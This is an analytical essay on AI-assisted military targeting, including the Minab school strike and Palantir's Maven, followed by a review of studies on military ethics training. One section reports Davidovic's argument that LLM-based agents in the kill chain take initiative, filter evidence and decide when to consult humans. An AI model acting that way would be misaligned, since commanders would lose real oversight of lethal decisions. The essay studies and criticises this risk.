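Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, publicly confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to sift data in the campaign, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). AI's role in the school strike is less certain. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to detect outdated or conflicting intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. No public evidence indicates that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself.

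In March, former officials and others familiar with the operation had told Semafor that human error caused the strike, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). The later account is compatible with this, because one human error may have been assuming that the software would catch the others. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgments.

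*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places Minab in a longer series of errors. In 2015, an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people. In August 2021, American forces misidentified ten civilians in Afghanistan and killed them in another strike. This history makes it hard to treat AI as the root of the problem, but it leaves open whether AI made the Minab error more likely.

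In March, about 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon what role AI played in selecting targets and whether a person had verified the bombed Iranian primary school as a target, according to The National's *US Democrats demand answers to Iran primary school bombing* (2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, part of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026, which it announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

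The five listed witnesses included Joe Chapa, the former Air Force officer who had defended the virtues of drone pilots, and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. None represented the Pentagon. Their testimony is informed opinion about military AI, not an official finding about Minab.

### Who answers for the harm

A responsibility gap exists if a machine contributes to a harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. In a well-known 2007 paper, Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons could create such a gap, because the programmers may be unable to foresee what a weapon will do, the commander may be unable to control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

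Decision-support software may leave a gap in responsibility even though a person approves the attack. Under Devitt's conditions, people can be blamed only if they understand the situation and have real control over the decision. An officer with 20 seconds and a one-line summary may meet neither condition, and the person who wrote the summary may not have known that anyone would attack based on it.

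An institution can still blame the officer. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators received much of the blame, although a light on the control panel had led them to believe that a valve had closed when it had stuck open. The same strike could produce both a responsibility gap, if nobody can fairly be blamed for it, and a moral crumple zone, if the officer is blamed anyway.

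The word "overreliance" risks making scapegoats of the staff who trusted Maven in the Minab case, because it directs attention to them. They may deserve criticism, but other people ordered the pace of the campaign, cut the civilian-harm teams and left the analyst's note in a separate system. The leaked account includes all of these failures, so it does not place the blame on the staff alone. Whether the Pentagon makes scapegoats of them will depend on whom it disciplines.

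Filler denies that AI creates any unavoidable responsibility gap, and attributes gaps to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. He compares a commander to a ship's captain who loses her post after a negligent collision, even though she was asleep when it happened. He also warns of a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and layers of procedure let leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised and not their own act. His naval rule ensures that someone answers for the ship, but it does not establish how much the captain was to blame, or what to do about a designer or minister outside the chain of command.

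Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, thinks scholars have not resolved the gap, partly because so much of their work concerns legal compliance. She treats responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force must answer to those it affects. By this standard, the families at Minab would need an account of what happened, even if an officer were disciplined in private.

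### When software takes the initiative

The Uruzgan drone crew decided which of the analysts' messages to pass on to the ground controller. Armed forces may soon give much of this filtering to AI agents. Jovana Davidovic argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that this would make the final approval meaningless. The agents she describes use a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, connected to tools such as databases and sensors. A commander could ask an agent in plain language which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent could redirect cameras, pick out traces of blue that match the hostage's clothing, and propose an answer.

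Older software stops for human input at points its designers fixed in advance. An agent can determine when it has enough evidence and when to consult a person, which Davidovic calls initiative. It also takes over interpretation by breaking the commander's goal into smaller tasks, reordering them as the situation changes, and reading new reports in light of stored ones. If one source reports four vehicles and another "a small convoy", the agent works out what the difference means. The agent may even have to interpret a written rule about when to consult a person.

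Davidovic requires human judgment to be part of the explanation for why one target was struck and not another. Davidovic thinks a commander who reasons only about evidence that an AI agent selected does not meet this requirement, even if the commander makes the final decision. In Davidovic's analogy, a police officer tells a prosecutor that the suspect was nearby and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the officer's omission explains the mistake.

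She doubts that judgment during design and testing could fill the gap, because an agent may later change its plan in ways that neither its developers nor the commander intended. She also does not expect people to supervise it in real time, since it would process too much data too quickly. They would need another AI system to help, and would end up judging whether the agents were working properly instead of whether the target was right.

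The analogy is persuasive about the danger but doesn't establish that the danger is unavoidable. A prosecutor can ask whether there is an alibi, and a commander can ask for the strongest evidence that a building is civilian, or have a separate team examine the raw reports. The Minab account also suggests that people and databases can hide decisive evidence even when no AI agent is involved. An agent adds a filter that works very fast and whose choices are hard to reconstruct. Davidovic acknowledges that nobody outside the armed forces knows how far they have gone with such systems, although the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". She considers a ban unrealistic and recommends better testing of people and agents together, and some limits that the language model cannot reinterpret.

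### Whether faster information can spare civilians

Speed and volume can also help civilians. Filler argues that a commander who rejects a more precise AI-enabled option for a slower, less discriminating human process accepts avoidable deaths to feel morally safe. The Minab strike offers some support for this argument, because evidence that the site had become a school already existed, and a program that compared the target list with recent images might have found it. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomaly. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already identified some anomalies.

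Whether faster targeting spares civilians depends on how the staff uses the time saved. Suppose software cuts the preparation of a target from three hours to ten minutes. The staff could use the saved time to look for signs of civilians, or prepare eighteen targets in the three hours that one used to take. More strikes can also outweigh better accuracy. If the share of mistaken strikes falls from 2% to 1% while the number of strikes rises from 100 to 400, mistaken strikes double from two to four.

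Speed matters most against a target that may soon move or fire, such as a rocket crew, because people could die if the strike is delayed. It matters less against a building that has stood in the same place for years. Planners may want to hit many such buildings at once to surprise the enemy, but they can check each one before the war begins.

### What an individual can prepare for

Training can teach officers to ask how old the latest photograph of a site is, who confirmed the site's current use, and whether the checks supporting an attack all depend on one database entry. An officer who learned that the photograph was seven years old would have good reason to request a new one. Training on a particular tool can also correct false expectations, such as the belief that Maven would detect outdated intelligence. Officers can practise saying "I have not verified this" when a commander expects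 a yes, and recording that answer. Whether they can then halt the attack depends on their authority.

Training does not give four reviewers who share 480 cases more than five minutes for each case. It also cannot connect two databases, restore a disbanded civilian-harm team or recover a report that an agent discarded without leaving a record. Engineers have to fix the databases and the agents, and senior leaders have to provide the staff. Even a reviewer who knows what to ask will still approve some targets without the necessary answers if nobody has time to provide them.

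The commander who sets the tempo, however, must judge how much time to allow for each case. Commanders can learn to do the arithmetic before they approve a plan. Four reviewers who spend 20 minutes on each case can review 120 targets in a shift. A commander who wants 480 must assign sixteen reviewers, attack fewer targets, or accept responsibility for giving each one five minutes.

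## Ethics training by discussion and dilemma, and what studies of it show

Ethics training by discussion lets people practise voicing doubts before they face a real decision. Members of a group say what they would do in a hard case and why, and the others challenge their reasons. In studies of such training in several armed forces, participants often reported better attitudes and sometimes better conduct, but few of the studies had a comparison group, and researchers rarely observed what trainees did afterwards. None of the studies tested operators using AI.

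### How a session works

The method draws on the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that moral reasoning develops in stages and that people adopt a better way of reasoning once they find their present one inadequate. A soldier may accept "the commander authorised it" as a sufficient reason until a friend asks how bad an order would have to be before he questioned it, and he has no answer. The US Army chaplain Kenneth Williams writes in *The Impact of Military Police Initial Entry Training on the Moral Judgment of Soldiers* that discussing dilemmas and taking other people's roles are the most effective ways to prompt this change. In a small group, people hear colleagues solve the same problem differently and have to deal with the difference.

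The US Army used this kind of training during the Iraq war. In surveys in 2006 and 2007, about one in seven soldiers in Iraq said they had damaged private property unnecessarily, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. The commanding general of one division ordered ethics training for all his soldiers, and the division's psychiatrist led the team that designed it. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) describes the session and its results.

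Soldiers who served together met in small groups with their own leader for 60 to 90 minutes. The leader used film clips and scripted questions because soldiers had complained that slide briefings did not work. The leader began with the Army's values, the basic law of war and the survey results on how common misconduct was.

The group then watched a scene of under three minutes from the film *Platoon*, in which a unit searches a village just after a serious fight. They discussed how to cope with the stress of such a moment and how much force would be excessive. The leader pointed out early warning signs, such as cursing, breaking things for no reason and killing animals.

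Two more clips dealt with killing non-combatants. One, also from *Platoon*, shows soldiers attacking villagers in a rage, which leaves little to debate. The other, 25 seconds from *Black Hawk Down*, raises the question of whether a child is a fighter, which the leader acknowledged can be difficult to tell.

Further scenes led to discussions of looting, wounded enemies, the rules of engagement and reporting. The leader explained that reporting can lead to an investigation, which can also reassure soldiers that they acted properly. The last part of the session covered conditions that make misconduct more likely, such as heavy combat, alcohol and distrust of leaders, and conditions that protect against it, such as sleep and debriefings. The designers encouraged leaders to connect every scene to situations their unit was facing.

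Senior leaders taught the session to their immediate subordinates, who then taught their own, so soldiers learned from the people whose orders they followed. A commander can say with authority how the unit will treat civilians, but soldiers may hold back in front of someone who writes their appraisals.

The Netherlands Defence Academy relies more on trained teachers. *Strengthening moral competence* describes its "train the trainer" course, which prepares non-commissioned officers to teach ethics. Participants study ethical theories and the law, and their discussions of dilemmas are meant to develop their own moral competence as well as their teaching. *Moral dilemmas in a military context*, a case study of such a course, describes tensions between military and personal values and explains why soldiers still find it hard to discuss dilemmas openly within a military culture.

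A drone squadron could use the transcript of the Uruzgan strike in a similar session. The leader might stop at the analysts' first report of children and ask the group what to tell the ground controller. One participant might want to wait for a clearer picture. Another might ask why the crew in the transcript reported a possible rifle without waiting. The leader could then ask when the squadron last received an unwelcome report and how it responded.

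This would give the crew practice at reasoning and speaking up. It would give them less practice at noticing details, because anyone who reads the transcript already knows that there may be children in the picture. A written dilemma has the same limitation, since its author has already picked out the details that matter.

### Reported misconduct before and after the training in Iraq

Warner and colleagues surveyed soldiers from one brigade of about 3,500. Their first sample was 397 soldiers who had answered an anonymous survey in August 2007, three to four months into a 15-month deployment. The brigade held the training between December and January. Three to four months later, the researchers invited another 500 randomly selected soldiers to answer the same questions, and 421 did.

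| Soldiers who said that they... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| had insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| had damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| had seen a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| had met ethical situations they didn't know how to handle | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
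| would report one for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |

All of these differences except the one for hitting and kicking were statistically significant. Support for torture to save a soldier's life also fell, from 38.8% to 27.3%. These are large changes for a session of at most 90 minutes. Even after the session, more than a third of the soldiers did not say they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

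The main weakness is the lack of an untrained brigade for comparison, so something other than the training could explain the difference between the surveys. Warner and colleagues point out that soldiers across Iraq who had been there longer reported more misconduct and were less willing to report a comrade, so without training the brigade's results should have got worse. This is a good argument, but an unusually quiet spring for this brigade could still explain the improvement.

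Heavy combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct in the study, and post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it once the researchers took combat into account. They note that the second sample had been through slightly more combat than the first, but soldiers counted combat since the start of the deployment, while the second sample reported misconduct only for the previous three months. In the first sample, 50% had come under attack or ambush after three to four months, compared with 51% in the second after ten months or more. The later months may therefore have been calmer, and soldiers who see less combat commit less misconduct.

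Soldiers may also have become less willing to admit misconduct. The researchers consider this unlikely because both surveys were equally anonymous. But anonymity protects people from punishment, and soldiers who have heard their leaders condemn an act may not want to admit it even to themselves. Reports of what unit members did fell by two-thirds, which is some evidence that behavior changed, because people have less reason to protect their self-image when they describe someone else.

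Personnel may also be more willing to stop a comrade than to report him. Between 2008 and 2010, the Canadian forces asked 2,512 of their personnel who had served in Afghanistan whether they would report Canadians who mistreated non-combatants and whether they would intervene. Depending on the task force, 73% to 92% said they might or would report them, and 85% to 97% said they might or would intervene. Intervening may come more easily because it can keep a comrade out of trouble. A sensor operator who says "hold" is intervening in this sense, so operator training could reasonably spend more time on how to interrupt than on how to report afterward.

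### What a score on a moral test means

Warner and colleagues asked soldiers what they had done, what they had seen and what they would do. Other researchers have used written tests of moral reasoning, because people cannot improve their score just by claiming to behave well. The best known is the Defining Issues Test. James Rest, who also proposed the four components of moral behaviour, developed it from Kohlberg's theory.

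The test presents five short dilemmas from civilian life. For each, the person rates 12 considerations that might bear on the decision, then ranks the four most important. The considerations are of three main kinds. Some concern personal interests, such as what friends will think. Others concern maintaining norms, such as obeying the law or the proper authority. The third kind, called "postconventional", appeals to ideals by which people can judge the norms themselves, such as whether a law treats everyone fairly.

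The first-ranked consideration earns four points, the second three, the third two and the fourth one, so each dilemma has 10 points and the whole test has 50. The main score is the percentage of these points that went to postconventional considerations:

P = 100 × (points for postconventional considerations / 50)

Someone who ranks postconventional considerations first and third in one dilemma earns 4 + 2 = 6 of its 10 points. A person who earns 12 of the 50 points across the five dilemmas gets a score of 24, which is the percentage earned. A newer score, called N2, also takes account of how clearly the person rates postconventional considerations above the others. Neither score depends on which action the person would choose, so two officers could disagree about a strike and both score highly.

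Williams gave this test to American military police recruits in the first and last weeks of their 19-week initial training, and could match both results for 120 of them. Their average P score was 24.3 at the start and 23.7 at the end. Considerations about norms received the largest share of the points both times, about 42%. The recruits had learned the Army's values, but mostly by memorising and reciting them. In group interviews, some said they had become better at critical thinking. They also described negative changes, including the loss of personal decision-making.

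These results suggest that teaching values without much argument does not change moral reasoning, although the study had no group that trained by discussion. Nineteen weeks should have been enough, since Williams cites successful programmes of about 12 weeks. More schooling does not guarantee progress either. Agarwal, Williams and Miller found in 2020 that a semester at the US National Defense University did not change how 132 senior military and civilian students reasoned.

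The Defining Issues Test is general, and an officer might reason well about a civilian dilemma but badly about a military one. *Assessing ethical reasoning among junior British army officers* (Arthur and Walker, 2021) used a test built from army dilemmas instead. In a test of this type, officers rate possible actions and reasons, then pick the best and worst of each. The scorer compares their choices with those of an expert panel. The army dilemmas make the test more relevant to the job, but a high score means agreement with the experts, so an officer with an unusual but well-founded answer could lose points.

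The Jubilee Centre's *Soldiers of Character*, a University of Birmingham report, found that British officers were better at identifying the worst actions than the best ones. The researchers suspect that officers may overemphasize avoiding risk. Officers also scored slightly lower on reasons than on actions, so some picked a good action without identifying the best case for it. Among infantry and artillery officers, scores were lowest in the period after they left Sandhurst, the British Army's officer academy. This does not show that Sandhurst or the first posting lowered anyone's score, because the researchers compared different officers at different career stages instead of following the same people.

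### Why a better score may not change conduct

Both kinds of test measure judgment, the second of Rest's four components. They reveal little about whether a person would notice the problem unprompted, care enough about it, or speak up.

In an experiment published in 2001, Norwegian researchers directly observed the conduct of 44 officer cadets. They kept the cadets awake for most of a week and then ordered them to attack a small camp, where the cadets expected to find dummies. The figures were living people, who began moving about in plain view before the order to fire. The instructors had secretly disabled the weapons. Twenty-six cadets tried to shoot, including 11 who had noticed something odd. Of the 18 who held their fire, 16 had realised the people were alive, but only one tried to warn the others.

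Those 16 cadets had noticed the problem and decided correctly for themselves. They would probably have earned full marks on a written test, but the test would not have shown that 15 of them stayed silent, which could have led to deaths. In the debriefing, many of the cadets were surprised that the others had not intervened.

Exhaustion also changes how people reason. In another Norwegian study, from 2010, many cadets who favoured principles when rested shifted towards rules after days without sleep. They did not become significantly more self-interested. A classroom test score may therefore overestimate how well a tired person will reason on a night shift, though a good rule may still guide someone too tired to reason from principles.

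*Training for Heat-of-the-Moment Thinking* (Messervey, Peach and colleagues, 2022) argues that ethics training in general has concentrated on attitudes and calm deliberation in classrooms, while operations can expose people to extreme conditions in which they think quite differently. This criticism applies to some operators more than others. A crew that watches a house for six hours has time for the reasoning practised in a seminar, but a reviewer with five minutes for each target has much less. For the reviewer, a discussion may be most useful if it provides one or two questions to ask about every target.

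### What people learn from a course

A one-week course in the Swiss Armed Forces produced some of the better evidence that people can learn to handle dilemmas. Participants worked through dilemmas together, using a set decision-making strategy. Researchers compared them with people who had not taken the course, but did not assign people to the groups at random. The participants improved at recognising what was morally and practically at stake, analysing the situation, comparing alternatives, justifying their decision and finding ways to make up for the harm it would cause.

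In a follow-up test, participants had kept their gains in awareness and in the steps of decision-making. The researchers did not report lasting gains in finding ways to make up for harm, which may need more practice. People taught to list alternatives should list more of them, so the results mainly show that participants learned the method and retained it. Learning it has some value for an officer who would otherwise accept the first option on a screen, but the results don't show whether participants made better choices on operations.

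In his doctoral research at the University of Birmingham, Parsons (2021) evaluated West Point's required course in ethics and philosophy. He tested 129 cadets before and after the course with an army dilemma test, and interviewed some of them. The 32 women started with higher scores and improved, while the 97 men did not improve overall. The main problem was that cadets of both sexes had trouble applying ethical concepts to unfamiliar or complex dilemmas unless someone had explicitly taught them how. They also struggled when two virtues conflicted, such as honesty and loyalty to a friend.

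The women's improvement is uncertain because the study had no comparison group, Parsons taught some of the classes himself, and 32 is a small number for drawing conclusions about women. These weaknesses matter less for the finding that students could not apply the course to unfamiliar dilemmas, because a teacher evaluating his own course has no obvious motive to report that. The finding matters for operators because their equipment changes faster than a syllabus. A cadet who has discussed prisoners and looting may not see how those discussions apply when software ranks houses.

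Longer immersion may achieve more. Andrew Bell, a researcher at the International Committee of the Red Cross, surveyed 1,126 people training to be US Army officers. They were spending four years at West Point, attending a part-time programme at civilian universities, or taking a three-month course. He asked some at the start of their training and others at the end whether they would risk their own unit's safety to limit civilian deaths.

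At the start, trainees on all three routes were undecided or put their own unit first. On the two routes with less training in the law of war and ethics, this changed little or not at all. By the end of West Point, cadets put protecting civilians ahead of protecting their unit. The shorter programmes did have some effect when the choice was between civilians and a military objective, and trainees may find it easier to give up an objective than to risk their friends' safety. Civilian students did not change during university, so growing older probably does not explain the shift at West Point. But West Point differs from the other routes in many ways besides hours of ethics teaching, and Bell compared different people at the start and at the end.

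Bell's findings are compatible with those of Parsons. Cadets may come to care more about civilians over four years without getting much better, in a single semester, at working out what to do when values conflict. In Rest's terms, caring more is mainly a gain in motivation, while working through such conflicts better would be a gain in judgment.

### Whether the effects reach a unit

Participants in the Dutch course go on to teach others, so its success also depends on their teaching. In *What Sticks?*, Van Baarle, Hartman and colleagues (2017) interviewed participants 6 to 12 months after the course. They asked how participants judged the training, how their own moral competence had developed and how the course had affected the ethics training they then gave. The delay is a strength, because by then the pleasant mood at the end of a course has faded and participants have tried to use what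 they learned. But the interviews record only what these teachers believe, and finding out whether the course affected the soldiers they taught would require testing or observing those soldiers.

Bell also asked American veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about the officers who had led them. Veterans said that leaders from West Point had enforced the law of war more than other leaders. Those leaders also seemed to put more emphasis on values and on protecting civilians, but both differences could have been due to chance. Units whose leaders called protecting civilians "the right thing to do" gave civilian protection much higher priority, even after Bell controlled for discipline, morale, the threat from the enemy and time under fire.

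Bell concludes that training can change conduct in war. His evidence makes this plausible but does not prove it, because each veteran described both the leader and the unit, and pride or bitterness about the unit could affect both ratings. He also relied on veterans' impressions of priorities rather than a count of people harmed. Still, both Bell's survey and the Iraq study point to the influence of the immediate leader. Warner and colleagues think their programme worked less through the film clips than through leaders who discussed the subject and made their expectations known.

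PRSB, the police registration board in the Australian state of Victoria, reports that a review of ethics training found that evaluators usually measure how participants react to a course, not how they behave or decide. Two recent military evaluations are examples.

*Aportes del método inductivo a la enseñanza de la ética militar* (Fernández Osorio, Miron and Whetham, 2025) evaluates an online course for mid-career officers at Colombia's joint war college. The course's 18 modules move from particular cases to general principles, and the teaching materials include playing cards with questions for debate. Of the 230 officers who answered a questionnaire in late 2023, 93% thought the course had prepared them well for their duties, and 88% thought military ethics improves cohesion. The researchers did not survey the officers beforehand and had no comparison group, so the officers may have held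 this view about cohesion before the course. Two of the three researchers work at King's College London, which supplies the course.

The US Army's "Leadership in Moral Awareness" training is instead meant to protect soldiers from moral injury. It teaches leaders to set clear expectations, connect the Army's values to moral awareness and promote forgiveness. Gonzalez (2025) reports in *WRAIR develops Leadership in Moral Awareness training to protect against moral injury* that, in an evaluation with 26 soldiers, more than 95% called the training important, clear and beneficial. These ratings are useful to know before spending more on the programme, but they are not evidence that it prevents moral injury or improves anyone's judgment.

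### Judgment or compliance

An army pays for ethics training and chooses its content, so the training may teach soldiers to judge for themselves or only to comply more reliably with the army's values. Warner and colleagues' results would look much the same either way. For example, a soldier might stop breaking furniture during searches because he has thought about the family who lives there, or because his sergeant has made clear that he must.

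Some of the training does aim at compliance. Fernández Osorio and colleagues write that a morally sound soldier is more likely to follow orders. In their course, students speak freely about whether it is always acceptable to challenge a superior's order, then work towards shared conclusions about the conduct expected of them under the law. Tests that compare students' answers with those of an expert panel also reward agreement. *Ethical Education in the German Armed Forces* (Ethik und Militär, 2019) describes orders and obedience as the organising principle of the military and reports that the German defence ministry planned to set standards for ethical training by service regulation.

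There is also a moral case for compliance. *Ethical education a central component of training and development* (2019), another article in the same journal, argues that people who must think hard about their ethics in every situation will sometimes break moral norms unintentionally, and that people who have not made the rules their own break them opportunistically. A platoon in which kicking a prisoner is unthinkable is better than one in which each member has to work out why it is wrong. The rules that the sleepless Norwegian cadets fell back on were also decent ones.

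Other evidence suggests that ethics education can lead soldiers to adopt values as their own rather than just obey them. Values held this way continue to guide a person when nobody is watching or when a superior ignores them. Soldiers in Iraq became more willing to report members of their own unit, even though the pressure not to is one of the strongest in military life. In Bell's survey, West Point graduates enforced the law of war more than other officers but were no stricter about rules in general. If their education had simply made them more compliant, they should have been stricter about both.

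None of this shows that the officers could recognise a case in which the army's usual answer is wrong. There is some reason for doubt, because Parsons's cadets confused related terms, such as empathy and compassion, and struggled when two virtues conflicted. A list of values cannot settle such a conflict, so independent judgment should show in how cadets handle it. Research may eventually provide more evidence. In 2024 a West Point instructor was studying whether a method called Moral Terrain Coaching affects cadets' moral reasoning and humility (Garcia, 2024, *Army cadets develop moral competency skills in coaching*).

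What soldiers learn depends heavily on how the leader runs the discussion. If the leader announces the right answer at the end of each clip, soldiers learn what the leader wants. That may be enough for looting, where the right answer is known in advance. But conscientious operators could disagree about the white truck at the well, so the leader has no single answer to announce. The group can still learn from defending more than one choice, especially if the most junior person speaks first and the leader sometimes loses the argument.

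## Practising moral judgment with the systems themselves

When people discuss a dilemma in a classroom, they practise reasoning, but someone else has already identified the problem, and nobody is tired or in a hurry. Some armed forces therefore put moral problems into military exercises, where trainees have to notice them while busy with other tasks. At West Point, cadets have begun to practise with software that simulates autonomous weapons. Such practice resembles an operator's job more closely than a discussion does, but there is little evidence yet that it improves judgment.

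### Moral problems in field exercises

Thompson and Jetly (2014), in *Battlefield ethics training*, argue for this approach. Like Messervey and colleagues, they are concerned about stress because it narrows attention, makes careful thought harder and gives emotion and habit more influence. They cite an American survey in which about 80% of soldiers and marines had been trained in how to treat non-combatants, yet about 25% had faced ethical situations in Iraq where they were unsure how to respond.

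Thompson and Jetly propose adding moral problems drawn from recent veterans' experience to the demanding exercises that units complete before they deploy. Soldiers would practise responding under pressure, beside the people they will deploy with, and could make mistakes without harming anyone, then try again.

Canadian troops about to leave for Afghanistan practised moral judgment in Exercise Maple Guardian, a three-week live exercise that included patrols, reconstruction work and mentoring of Afghan police. A soldier might come across a woman being beaten, or hear that members of the Afghan security forces were committing theft or sexual abuse. Exercise controllers checked whether the soldier responded and whether every level of command handled the report properly. If anyone failed to do so, the controllers could repeat the event, add another, or stop the exercise to talk to the leaders.

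Exercises that follow the report up the chain would be especially useful for remote crews. At Uruzgan, the analysts noticed the children and reported them, but the warning had been weakened by the time it reached the ground controller. An exercise that tested only the analysts would not have revealed this failure.

Thompson and Jetly report no comparison between troops who trained with such scenarios and troops who did not. They acknowledge that the scenarios would add work to crowded training schedules, and that soldiers who become more alert to moral problems may be more vulnerable to distress, at least at first. They also want training to address the bullying and isolation that can follow when a soldier criticises comrades. The choice of scenario affects what soldiers learn. A beating is obviously wrong, so it mainly gives them practice at taking action. A scenario with two small figures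 beside a suspected rocket truck would require them to notice and reason more.

Major Ben Ordiway, an instructor at West Point, thinks ordinary tactical training already contains enough moral problems, and that soldiers only need help seeing them. Dower-Rogers (2023), in *USMA Philosophy and Officership instructor incorporates moral coaching into tactical training*, describes Ordiway coaching a cadet who had just come upon a wounded enemy soldier in an exercise. Ordiway asked how much the cadet had slept (four hours), whether he had eaten, who was nearby and whether the enemy was armed. The cadet recalled that his heart was beating fast and that he felt anxious, angry and confused.

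Ordiway then asked which duties those feelings related to. The cadet named a duty to protect his squad by eliminating a threat and a duty not to inflict unnecessary harm, and Ordiway suggested that his actions might show which he had put first. Ordiway ended by asking how someone the cadet admired would have responded, and what the cadet had learned that he could share. A drone crew could have a similar conversation after a simulated mission, starting with how they felt when the analysts reported children. Messervey and colleagues likewise propose teaching personnel to name their emotions, as one way to reduce the effect of stress on their decisions.

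West Point tested this method, called Moral Terrain Coaching, during a field exercise in 2024. Garcia reports that researchers randomly assigned 42 of 56 platoon mentors to coach their cadets, while the other 14 gave only their usual counselling. The coaches held 386 sessions of 25 minutes each. Coached cadets reported more moral humility, which includes being willing to admit mistakes and learn from others, and a stronger desire to improve traits such as courage and honesty.

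Random assignment makes this design stronger than those of most studies of ethics discussions. However, the cadets described themselves just after talking about people they admired and what they had learned, so their answers may partly reflect that conversation. Comparing how coached and uncoached cadets treated the next wounded enemy in the exercise would have been a better measure, and observers could have done this.

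### Moral judgment without enough sleep

Field exercises can also show how people judge when they are exhausted. Olsen, Pallesen and Eid (2010), in *The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers*, tested 71 Norwegian naval and army officer cadets on five dilemmas, both when rested and when short of sleep, in varying order. For the sleep-deprived condition, the cadets had slept about two and a half hours a night for five days, according to *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, a later study by other researchers.

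The overall shift from principles to rules did not occur in all cadets. The 24 who had reasoned best when rested lost much of their principled reasoning and became more self-interested as well as more rule-bound, while the 23 weakest reasoners showed no effect.

Part of that contrast is probably statistical. People chosen for an unusually high score on one day tend to score lower on another, so some of the decline among the best reasoners would have happened even with a good night's sleep. The weakest reasoners' scores should have risen for the same reason, so the lack of change may conceal a real decline.

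Five nights of such short sleep are more typical of a ranger course than of a drone squadron. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* found the same shift from principles to rules during ordinary night work, but the decline was much smaller. The review *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* describes a study in which people cheated more after a week of sleeping five to six hours a night. The review found few studies of ethical decisions, so the effect of a normal night rota on an operator's moral judgment remains uncertain.

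Tiredness also affects what people notice. Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013), in *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers’ ability*, tested 62 naval cadets in linked ship simulators, once rested and once after five days of the same short sleep. After a briefing, the cadets had 20 minutes to plan an operation. Each then had ten minutes to list every tactical and moral problem that might arise, such as being unable to tell enemies from local people. Three expert raters, who did not know which cadets were tired, sorted and scored the answers.

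Rested cadets foresaw an average of 2.96 moral problems, and tired cadets foresaw 2.02. The average number of tactical problems foreseen fell from 4.70 to 3.51. The average quality of each answer did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest that cadets still thought of obvious problems, such as reducing collateral damage, because training had made these almost automatic. If so, drilling a few moral questions could help tired operators, but it would help less with unusual problems that the drills don't cover.

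The researchers also told the cadets to look for moral problems, an instruction that operators usually don't get. Without it, a tired crew might think of fewer problems. A squadron could compensate by having a rested officer write the list of problems before the shift.

These experiments show what people lose when they are tired, but not that practising while tired prevents the loss. They give commanders better evidence for letting crews sleep than for adding sleepless nights to their training.

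### The West Point software

West Point's philosophy department and the Californian company Perceptronics Solutions have developed software called Training Ethical Employment of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (TEELAWS). The software focuses on the commander who decides which tasks to give an autonomous weapon. Bartelt (2026) reports in *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that instructors were testing it in PY201, the philosophy course that Parsons evaluated.

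In 2019, Parsons's students learned to program ground robots with ethics and then fought mock battles with them, according to the West Point Association of Graduates' *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019). TEELAWS puts more emphasis on the person using the machine. Its cadet designers first asked what a commander needs to know and be able to do to exercise the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that American policy requires. They answered with a theory of moral agency that has four aspects, each corresponding to a part of the software.

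The first aspect is understanding, so cadets study what the weapon can and cannot do and the relevant facts of the scenario. Someone needs to know whether a weapon can tell an ambulance from an army lorry before they can responsibly send it to a road that both use.

The second aspect is appreciation, which Bartelt names but does not explain. Doctors assess four abilities with similar names when they decide whether a patient can consent to treatment. They use "appreciation" to mean recognising that the facts apply to one's own situation. A patient might know the risks of an operation but not believe they apply to her. If the designers mean something similar, a commander could know the weapon's error rate but not recognise that an error on this road could kill the family at the well.

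Cadets practise the third aspect, choice, in tactical decision games. They receive a situation with an enemy, terrain and perhaps civilians, and decide how to combine autonomous weapons with human teams. To plan an ambush, for example, they break it into smaller tasks and use a "tension table" to assign each one to the weapon, another human or the commander. They then check whether the weapon can do the tasks they have delegated to it.

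A table for an ambush might list watching the road, identifying an approaching vehicle, opening fire and dealing with survivors. A cadet might give the first task to the weapon without much worry but hesitate over the second. At the fourth, the cadet may realise that the plan leaves nobody close enough to accept a surrender. The table helps by splitting the decision to use the autonomous weapon into several decisions. But the method depends on the cadet listing the right tasks, because the cadet won't go on to consider any that are left out.

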